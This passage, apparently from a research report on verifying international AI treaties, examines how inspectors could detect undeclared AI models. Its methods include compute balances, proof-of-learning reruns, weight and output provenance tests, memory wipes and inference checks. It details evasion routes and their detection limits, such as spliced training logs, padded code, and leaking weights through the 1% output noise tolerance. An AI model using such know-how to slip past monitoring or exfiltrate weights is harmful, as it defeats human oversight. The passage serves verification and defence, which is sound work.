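Taking the geometric mean of each pair gives 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, or about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if all three low estimates were right and $1.2 billion if all three high ones were.

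*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period made up 9.6% of what it spent on R&D computing, or about $480 million. The other $4.5 billion would have paid for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5.

OpenAI spent the money on testing ideas at different scales, generating artificial training data, basic research, and training models that it never released. A treaty declaration might have to include those unreleased models, but a cloud bill doesn't list their training separately from the other work.

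Denain and Wu caution that spending is not the same as operations performed, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The real experiments therefore involved less computing than the spending suggests. This doesn't help an inspector much, because if some of the "experiments" were actually a hidden training run, the chips would have been working at a training run's efficiency.

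The estimate of R&D compute not used for final training runs is smaller when it is based on chips instead of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the average over the year would be about 214,000. If R&D had the same share of these chips as it had of the spending, the R&D compute not used for final runs could have been enough for about seven runs the size of GPT-4.5.

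The two methods give different results for 2024 because, at $2 an hour, OpenAI's total computing bill of $6.8 billion would have rented about 390,000 H100s all year, far more than the company seems to have had. It may have paid more for the same work on older chips, or Epoch AI's assumption about the research cost may be wrong. The results are much closer for 2025, when the reported cloud bill of $16 billion would have rented about 910,000 chips at that price and steady growth in capacity implies an average of about 900,000. Comparisons like this could help inspectors spot a false figure, but for 2024 they would have shown a large discrepancy at a company that, as far as anyone knows, was hiding nothing.

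The remainder has grown since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing in 2025 at about $9 billion, although GPT-5, released that year, probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, OpenAI could pay for more than 60 training runs that each cost as much as GPT-4.5's.

### Two smaller companies

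In January 2026 the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu used these to repeat the calculation. The last column of the table shows how many 10²⁶ FLOP training runs the remaining spending could have bought. This assumes $2 per chip-hour, an H100's peak speed, and utilisation between 15% and 35%, the range Denain and Wu use for ordinary training.

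| Company and period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Remainder | 10²⁶ runs it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | 12 to 28 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Even at $1.50 an hour, MiniMax's remainder falls just short of a 10²⁶ run, although it would be enough at 50% utilisation. Z.ai's remainder could have been enough to train one hidden model if its engineers were efficient. The true remainder is larger, because the published figure covers only computing bought from others and Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment.

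The shares are uncertain. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without that family of models the company's share for final runs would be about 12%. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D computing on something other than the models they released. An inspector would probably find the same at other developers, so could not treat a large remainder as a sign of cheating.

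### Checking the declared work

To reduce the remainder, a party has to prove that its declared work took place and needed as many chips as it claims. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much chip time the declared work accounts for. Inspectors can assume that the work ran about as efficiently as possible and calculate the chip-hours it needed. They can also estimate the number of operations from physical measurements of the chips, or match the chips' patterns of power use and data traffic to known kinds of work. The last two methods need detailed readings taken while the work was running, so inspectors would usually have only the first method for old training runs.

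Alder's training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 140 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation, they will calculate that the run needed only 112 million chip-hours, and an honest developer won't be able to explain the other 28 million. But if they assume 40% and the run actually achieved 50%, the developer could have used those 28 million chip-hours to train a hidden model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training logs usually record the speed of a run, so inspectors could calculate the actual utilisation if they could trust the logs.

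Inspectors could test the logs by repeating part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would control access to training data, describes the records needed. The developer supplies a series of checkpoints and, for each one, lists the data used to reach it and the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that sets how much to adjust each weight. An inspector loads a checkpoint, trains it on the listed data, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Researchers call this proof of learning. Checking every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so inspectors would check a sample.

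Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and has invented 100 of them. An inspector who re-runs 30 segments at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the invented ones, using 3% of the computing that the original training took. For Alder, that would still occupy 1,000 H100s for about six months. If the company had kept only Alder's 40 checkpoints, re-running the training between just two consecutive checkpoints would take those chips nearly five months.

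Sampling works badly against some kinds of fraud. A developer could join the first half of one run to the second half of another, so that only the segment at the join is false. A sample of 30 segments would miss it 97% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest tests that take little compute and can be applied to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer could also write "training" code that ignores the data and overwrites the weights with finished values, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well as run it.

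Even a perfect match would not prove that the training used all the chip time the party claims for it. The party might say it ran a job five times when it ran it once, or supply code padded with useless calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues propose looking for duplicate jobs and searching the code for padding, which they consider the hardest of these tricks to catch.

The inspectors also need somewhere to do this. Developers won't hand their weights, data and code to a rival government, and the inspectors can't trust a computer that the developer controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using a data centre that both sides have checked and agree is secure, but says this would be hard to arrange.

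Reconstructing old runs depends on what records the developer kept. The final runs of famous models are the most likely to have good records, but nobody doubts that those runs took place. Experiments are much harder to reconstruct, because a company may have run thousands, many of them failures, and deleted the files when nobody expected to need them again. In OpenAI's case, most of the money went on this kind of work.

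The cost of storage is a weak reason to delete the records of large runs. A full training checkpoint for a trillion-weight model might take about 14 terabytes, because it includes the optimiser's state. At Baker and colleagues' price of $90 for two terabytes, the drives for 1,000 such checkpoints would cost about $630,000, while Alder's training would have cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. A government that expected to join a treaty could order its developers to start keeping these files well before it signed.

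### What has to be in place before training starts

Researchers have designed stronger proofs of how a developer trained a model, but most need preparation before training begins. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two checks, only one of which needs such preparation. In that check, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. This makes it much harder to construct a false training history from a finished model, but a developer cannot make the commitment for a run that is already over.

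The other check relies on models briefly memorising the data they have just been trained on. If a checkpoint came from the listed data, it should perform unusually well on the part used most recently in training. Inspectors could try this on old checkpoints if the developer had also kept the data. In experiments, the two checks and related tests caught every attack known at the time from research on proof of learning. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that the memorisation test often fails to detect extra data that the developer has not declared.

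Their own method, designed to make research papers more trustworthy, produces a certificate during training. At each step, the software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data, and links it to the previous record so that nobody can quietly change it later. It also repeats some steps at random to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. A trillion-weight model would be 500 times larger than the largest they tested. They consider methods based on zero-knowledge proofs usually too slow, since one of the faster ones takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

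Other proposals would collect evidence from the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's saved code, data and checkpoints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all the data entering and leaving a computing cluster, so that the operator could later show that its declared work matched the traffic. This would not cover computers that the operator has hidden. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current flowing into a chip, including cases where training was disguised as the declared work of serving users.

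It is very unlikely that anyone has kept such evidence by chance. Baker and colleagues calculate that a device recording all the traffic of a single chip or server would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Three of their six layers of verification rely on equipment that would have to be working during the training: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which can also turn up evidence about the past.

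| Method | What it needs | Use on finished training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute balance | Chip, power and billing records | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Re-running segments | Checkpoints, data, code and similar hardware | Only if the developer kept them |
| Memorisation test | Checkpoints and data | Only if the developer kept them |
| Committed random seed | A commitment before training | No |
| Training certificate | Special software throughout the run | No |
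| Chip snapshots, traffic records and sensors | Equipment in place during the run | No |

Much of this equipment isn't ready for new training either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research, and that the ones governments could use now are a poor fit. Each month without suitable mechanisms adds more training that inspectors could check only from ordinary business records.

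### What the balance leaves out

Even with complete access to the chips, inspectors could not recover what ordinary records had missed. A reactor's graphite retains physical evidence of the reactor's past operation, but chips have no known equivalent, and their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Chips do wear out with use, but nobody has shown how to tell from this wear whether a chip was used to train a language model or to recommend videos in a given period.

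Recommendation systems and scientists' physical simulations commonly run on the same hardware as AI training. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta's recommendation systems may have used about half of the company's AI chips in mid-2025. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move this other work to different chips, or prove what it was with methods similar to those for AI training. Neither measure would help with work done two years ago, so a party could attribute a hidden training run's chip use to almost any other work that needs a lot of chips.

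Models that a party bought, downloaded or stole do not appear in its balance, because their training belongs in the balance of a maker that may be in another country.

Computing records would also miss part of the computing behind a distilled model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If MiniMax trained a student model on them, its records would include only the student's training, and the far larger amount of computing used to train the teacher would be in Anthropic's records. A party with too few chips to have trained a frontier model could still have a fairly good imitation of one, or an exact copy.

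## What else could reveal an undeclared model?

Besides checking computing records, inspectors could look for evidence of an undeclared model in the models that the party did declare, because developers build models from other models. They could then turn to the reports that developers write about their models and the people they employ to run them.

### Comparing weights

Researchers have developed provenance tests, which estimate whether one model descends from another. The most direct ones compare the weights.

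Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units has no effect on what the model does, so there is no reason for similar units to end up in the same positions in two models that began with different random weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but normally leaves every unit in the same position.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models are related. The software takes the same layer from both models, pairs each row in one with a similar row in the other, and checks whether row 1 matches row 1, row 2 matches row 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the matches come out in random order. With only ten rows, the chance of all of them matching in order by luck would be one in 3.6 million.

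The researchers tried the test on 21 published models with the same design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the fine-tuned models had received additional training equal to more than a third of its parent's. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

This version of the test assumes that nobody has altered the weights to disguise their origin. A second version doesn't need that assumption and also works on models with different designs. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, as expected, and it clearly identified every related pair the researchers tried. It could also show which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used to build a 3-billion-weight one.

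Inspectors would need a very low rate of false alarms because they would make many comparisons. A register of 200 files contains 19,900 pairs, so a test that was wrong about 1% of unrelated pairs could produce nearly 200 false leads. Weight comparisons can meet a much stricter standard, since unrelated models are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

### Comparing outputs

A party may let inspectors query a model without letting them examine its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random snippets of text and count how often both predict the same next fragment. They then do the same with the suspect and several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others, they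 treat the two as related.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships. Some errors are hard to avoid. Two unrelated medical models may give similar outputs because they were trained on similar textbooks, and a heavily retrained model may no longer resemble its parent. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, and the hypothetical Alder has 250 times as many. The researchers also assumed that developers were not trying to evade the test, which a treaty's inspectors could not assume.

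### Recognising a teacher from its student

Neither test is designed to find the teacher of a distilled model. Zhu and colleagues treat a student as independent of its teacher because the student's weights started as a separate set of random numbers and it was trained only on the teacher's text.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the effect of that text. They need an earlier version of the student, from before the suspected distillation, and some text from each candidate teacher. For each text, they measure the average error that each version makes when it predicts the next fragment. A teacher's score is

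earlier version's error − later version's error.

If the student has become much better at predicting one candidate's text than the others', that candidate is probably the teacher.

The researchers trained 24 student models, discarded five that distillation had not improved, and tested the other 19 against four candidate teachers. The method picked the right teacher every time. It also correctly identified DeepSeek's R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven published models. But it needed R1's written reasoning as well as its answers, and got none of the seven right with the answers alone.

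Finding an undeclared model is harder, because the real teacher may not be among the candidates an inspector tests. Rawat and colleagues simulated this by removing the real teacher. When they set the test's threshold using other students of the same teachers, the test never wrongly identified a remaining candidate as the teacher. It made that mistake for five of the 19 students when they set the threshold using only other teachers' students. Accuracy over all trials, with and without the real teacher, was 83% with the first threshold and 60.5% with the second. An undeclared teacher would be new to inspectors, so the lower figure is the better guide to how well the test would work for them.

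Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, report better results when the teacher is known. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect, with a false alarm rate of about 2%, but it requires access to the teacher and a record of the questions the student's developer put to it. A company could use the test to show that somebody had distilled its model, but inspectors could not use it to discover a teacher they did not already know about.

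### How a declared model could expose a gap

Suppose a party lists two programming models and says it trained each from scratch. Inspectors compare the weights and find that the models are related, so either one is the parent of the other or both descend from a third. If neither matches any other listed or public model, the inspectors have good reason to ask for the missing ancestor.

Finding a missing teacher would take more evidence. Suppose the company that owns Alder declared its three distilled students but not Alder itself. Inspectors might wonder how such small models became so capable, and notice that a trillion fragments of the training data read like a model's output. They could then test whether any of the listed or public models was the teacher. If none fitted, the company might say that it had bought the text from a foreign AI service, and inspectors could ask that service for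 its records. If inspectors later found some of Alder's reasoning in an old log, they could in principle test the students against it without Alder's weights.

None of this works for a model with no relatives on the list. A party could train a model from scratch, or steal a copy of one, and store it without using it to make other models. The listed models would then contain no evidence of it. This is particularly likely for a party's newest model, because its developers have had the least time to build on it. That model may also be the party's most capable.

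### Documents and internal use

When staff test a model, connect software to it, or compare later models with it, its name begins to appear in files. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit AI developers to interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. Inspectors could compare every model name they found with the declaration.

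| Source | Possible sign of an unlisted model | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Scores for a model with no entry | It was an early checkpoint of a listed model |
| Code | A setting that names an unknown model | The developer later renamed the model |
| Internal service log | Answers from a model with no entry | Another company was hosting the model |
| Product plan | A launch date for an unknown model | The company never trained it |

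Inspectors could quickly rule out many of these explanations if each entry in the declaration listed every name the developer had used for the model, and when. Otherwise they might spend weeks tracing nicknames that turn out to refer to declared models.

Dated evaluation reports would be especially useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives conclusions about what it calls the "July 15th models". If a treaty had taken effect on 15 July, inspectors could have checked whether Anthropic's list included every model discussed in the private version.

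Inspectors could also use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many models are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose 30 models appear in evaluation reports, 25 in service logs, and 20 in both. The logs include two-thirds of the models in the reports. If they also include two-thirds of all the company's models, the total is 25 ÷ ⅔, or about 37. The two sources together include 35 different models, so about two are missing from both.

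This calculation assumes that a model named in the reports is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. In practice, a popular model would probably appear in both and a model in storage would probably appear in neither, so the estimate would usually be too low. The calculation would be useless for a secret project whose staff had always kept it off the company's ordinary systems.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

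Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, and whistleblower programmes ready to use, but they say it is unclear how effective either would be. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

Financial regulators have shown that rewards can bring in useful information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The firm paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. The law supported these whistleblowers, but an engineer who reports a government's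 secret model to foreign inspectors may face a treason charge, and might need asylum as well as money.

The number of people who know about a model makes a large difference. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 87% for a training project with 200 staff but only 5% for five people who know about a copied file. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal that someone trained a model than that someone kept a copy of one. An engineer who worked on the training might honestly tell inspectors that the company had deleted the model, without knowing that a colleague had saved a copy.

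The formula also overstates how reliable whistleblowing is, because colleagues don't decide independently whether to report. If all 200 trust their government's reasons for secrecy, or all fear prison, the chance that anyone reports could be close to zero.

A government might also stop staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give everyone a routine reason to meet an inspector and make a whistleblower less conspicuous. Interviewers could ask ten engineers separately which models they had used that year and compare the answers. Honest engineers would forget some models and confuse others, so inspectors should respond to a discrepancy by checking the records, not treat it as proof of a lie. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Even people who want to cooperate may be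 afraid to tell the truth, as the Iraqi scientists were about the anthrax near Saddam's palace.

### National intelligence

A spy or an intercepted message could reveal a model that nobody at the company would discuss with inspectors, and governments can collect such intelligence without the other side's consent. But they often can't say how they got it, so other parties may be unable to judge whether it is true. Intelligence can also be badly wrong, as American assessments of Iraq's weapons were in 2003.

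Some arms control treaties protect intelligence gathering. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Ten clauses prohibited interference with satellite monitoring and similar methods, and seven prohibited concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two parties, so including them in a treaty with many parties would be new. Such clauses would help more with data centres than with stored models, because a satellite can photograph a cooling plant but not a file on a drive, and governments are unlikely to agree to let rivals break into their companies' networks to look for one.

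Intelligence helps inspectors only if someone acts on it. One state can demand a challenge inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have not done so when the suspect had a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. No state would then have to accuse another, but a model in storage would not trigger an inspection because it isn't running.

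### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading companies began letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Syzov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) says that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can remove certain categories of information from them, including details of how its models are built.

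This is probably the closest existing arrangement to what treaty inspectors would need. People with internal tools and colleagues who talk freely could easily come across a model that nobody had mentioned to them. But METR is there to assess risk, so it has little reason to search old storage for abandoned checkpoints. Having the same tools as a risk team also doesn't guarantee access to every project, and even Anthropic's risk staff may not know about every file the company has.

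METR might also be unable to publish what it found. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to give its main conclusions about risk. A treaty would need to guarantee inspectors a similar minimum right to tell the other parties that a model was missing from the list, even if they could not describe the model.

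OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

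The terms limit which models each assessor can examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to "a handful" of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes terms that give the team access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

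These terms suit a study of how particular models behave, but they would not let the assessors confirm that they had seen every model. OpenAI selects much of what they see, and they can't ask for a model they don't know exists. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar limit, because METR depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to each identify and provide their most capable internal model or models.

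The publication rules would also make a search harder. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an unlisted model, Apollo might therefore be unable to publish that. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. Treaty inspectors should have both rights, so that the other parties could see from a pattern of refusals where nobody had been able to look.

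### What a clean search proves

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a party has a hidden model. They carry out a search that would find such a model half the time, and they find nothing. Among 100 such parties, 20 would have a hidden model, and the search would find ten of those models. Ten of the 90 parties with a clean result would still have one, so a clean result lowers the chance that a party has a hidden model from 20% to about 11%.

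This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If *h* is the chance of a hidden model before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find one, the chance after a clean search is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)].

If a second search with the same 50% detection rate also found nothing, the chance that a hidden model exists would fall to about 6%, and a third such search would lower it to 3%. These figures hold only if the searches miss models for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that none of the searches can find 40% of hidden models, such as unused copies on disconnected drives. Each search would then have to find five-sixths of the rest to reach a 50% detection rate overall.

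| Clean searches | Chance of a hidden model if searches fail independently | Chance if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 9.1% |

If the search methods share a blind spot, the chance never falls below about 9%, however many searches inspectors carry out. Several methods for finding AI models do share one. A stolen model that nobody has run is missing from its holder's compute balance, has no descendants among the declared models and does not appear in service logs. Inspectors would learn little more from three clean results from these methods than from one. They would learn more from a method that could find such a copy, for example interviewing the few people who might have handled it, even if that method was less reliable overall.

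Nobody knows the real detection rate of any of these searches. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which a team acts as a cheating party. For example, a company could hide ten harmless models and let inspectors look for them. If they found five, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 50%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. A search that found nothing would then leave a 4% to 17% chance that there was a hidden model. The detection rate in a real case might be lower than in the exercise, because a government protecting a military secret would probably take more care than a company running a drill.

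Governments would also disagree before the search about how likely a hidden model was. A rival government that initially put the chance at 50% would still put it at 33% after the search that lowered the inspectors' estimate to 11%. The rival and the inspectors could agree on the findings and still disagree about whether to rely on the declaration.

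## If a hidden copy cannot be ruled out, what can be checked instead?

No search can reliably find an unused copy of a model on a disconnected drive. But a stored model has no effect until somebody runs it, so inspectors could instead monitor what a party runs on its chips.

### Storing and copying a model

At 16 bits per weight, the hypothetical Alder takes up two terabytes. A drive that writes a gigabyte a second can copy it in about 33 minutes, and an ordinary data-centre link can move it in 40 seconds. The copy needs no electricity, cooling or special building, so power meters and satellites can't detect it. Even if inspectors watch engineers erase every disk in a data centre, a copy someone made the week before still exists.

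### Proving that a machine has been erased

Inspectors can check that a particular machine has overwritten its memory, even if they can't rule out a copy elsewhere. In a proof of secure erasure, they have the machine fill its memory with random numbers, then return the numbers at locations they choose at random. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that still holds a model has no room for all of them.

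A dishonest operator could pass the test by getting the answers from another computer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that most earlier software methods assume this can't happen. They designed three methods that work even when the operator has outside help, as long as the connection to the other computer is relatively slow.

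*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes the company's first attempts to apply this work to AI servers. The inspectors send a short seed, and the server calculates the numbers from it. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so the server can't recreate a missing number without recalculating many others. Amodo assumed that a server would have a millisecond to answer, which is enough time for its processor to calculate about 41,000 hashes. Recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536, so a server that answers in time must have stored the number.

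Amodo Design ran tests on Nvidia's H200 chips and estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply after the first few gigabytes. The company expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, and it has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

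All the connected machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move a model from one disk to another ahead of the test. Asking the questions is a small part of the work. A full rack holds about 500 terabytes, and Alder would occupy 0.4% of that, so 750 questions about random locations would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one where it was stored.

Shutting down 100,000 chips for a day would cost about $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a large company could afford once. A bigger problem is that the operator would have to keep its customers' data somewhere else during the wipe, and inspectors would have to make sure no hidden model was copied back with it.

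### Letting monitored chips run only registered models

A wipe can't show that a party has no other copies, but it can give a known data centre a clean start. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival governments could then check that the chips there run only approved models. If the approved models were those on the treaty's register, the check could work like this:

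1. The party registers a hash of each model's weights, along with the software and settings needed to run it.
2. Inspectors count the chips in each known data centre and monitor who enters the building.
3. The operator wipes the machines and reloads them with registered models, and inspectors check the hashes.
4. Devices called network taps hash all the data entering and leaving each group of chips. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
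5. Inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the data behind them to a sealed audit room inside the data centre.
6. Computers in the audit room run the registered model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded output.
7. If the two don't match, the parties investigate.

The register must include more than the hash of the weights because other factors also affect the output. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) says a registry would have to specify details such as how the software splits text into fragments, how it chooses each new fragment, and which version is running. Otherwise, an honest operator could fail the check after a routine update.

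The wipe would achieve little if the operator could load a hidden model the next day. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online analysis of methods like these, estimates that a rack answering text questions receives about 20 kilobytes a second, so inspectors could limit its incoming traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, Alder would take about 230 days to load, or 58 days if the party had compressed it to four bits per weight. Wiping the rack every month would delete either version before it finished loading, but a small distilled model of 10 gigabytes would load in 28 hours.

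The network taps don't exist yet in the form a treaty would need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would also remove messages an operator might hide in the timing of the data.

Neither government would trust the other's computers in the audit room. Cankaya proposes at least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no result leaves the room unless the systems agree. The heavy calculation can run on AI chips that nobody trusts, because those chips receive the input but not the operator's claimed output. A small secure computer then compares the chips' output with the claimed one.

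Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have used another model, described its setup wrongly or had a technical fault. If the audit computers give different results, somebody has to find out why before any result leaves the room. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate, so that a cheating party couldn't simply blame its equipment.

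Random checks can cover a very large data centre. If inspectors check 3,000 outputs and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all outputs are false, however many there are. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the capacity is 100 chips, enough to hold four copies of Alder. If inspectors repeated the checks daily, with 300 outputs each day, a party that falsified 0.1% of its outputs every day would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going undetected for a month.

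These checks cover only data that crosses the taps. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a "proof of memory" to limit hidden work inside the racks. Inspectors rerun the declared work, measure how much memory it needs, and compare this with how much the machines have. A rack with 100 of Nvidia's B100 chips has 19.2 terabytes of memory. If the declared work accounts for 95% of that, 0.96 terabytes remain, which is too little for Alder at 16 bits but enough for the four-bit version.

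### Checking which model produced an output

Rerunning a model on the same input doesn't always give exactly the same results. Chips round off their calculations, so a total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the type of chip and the number of requests it handles at once. Occasionally the difference makes the model choose another word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

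*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether a recorded output differs from the registered model's predictions by more than rounding would explain. To get those predictions, the inspector runs the recorded input and output through the registered model with the same settings and random seed. If the operator used other weights or a more compressed version, the differences should be larger than those from rounding. The model can process a finished answer in one pass, which is faster than writing it one fragment at a time.

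In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a similar check to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out inside its ordinary answers. They tested it on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights and found that it could give strong protection at minimal extra cost to the operator. A treaty would need this kind of protection to stop people from making more unlisted copies after the first declaration.

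But these tests have to tolerate some differences. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, about 1% of a server's outputs could come from an undeclared model without current prototypes flagging it. Checking more outputs would not solve this, because inspectors can't distinguish that 1% from ordinary noise. That 1% could also be enough to leak a model. If a rack sends 100 kilobytes a second and can hide data in 1% of that, it would take 63 years to leak Alder, but a thousand racks, each leaking a different part, would take 23 days.

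Inspectors might be able to remove the noise altogether. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that software can reproduce the rounding errors exactly, even on different hardware. The operator has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, but doesn't have to slow down its chips. Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights. The software is not yet optimised for speed, and the method doesn't work with some operations whose order is unpredictable.

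Zero-knowledge proofs that a registered model produced an output would make the audit room unnecessary. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 text fragments. The pass itself would take about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. Proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size. If this held for Alder, each proof would take about two chip-hours, and 25 chips could produce 300 proofs a day. That would be affordable for random checks, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model that large.

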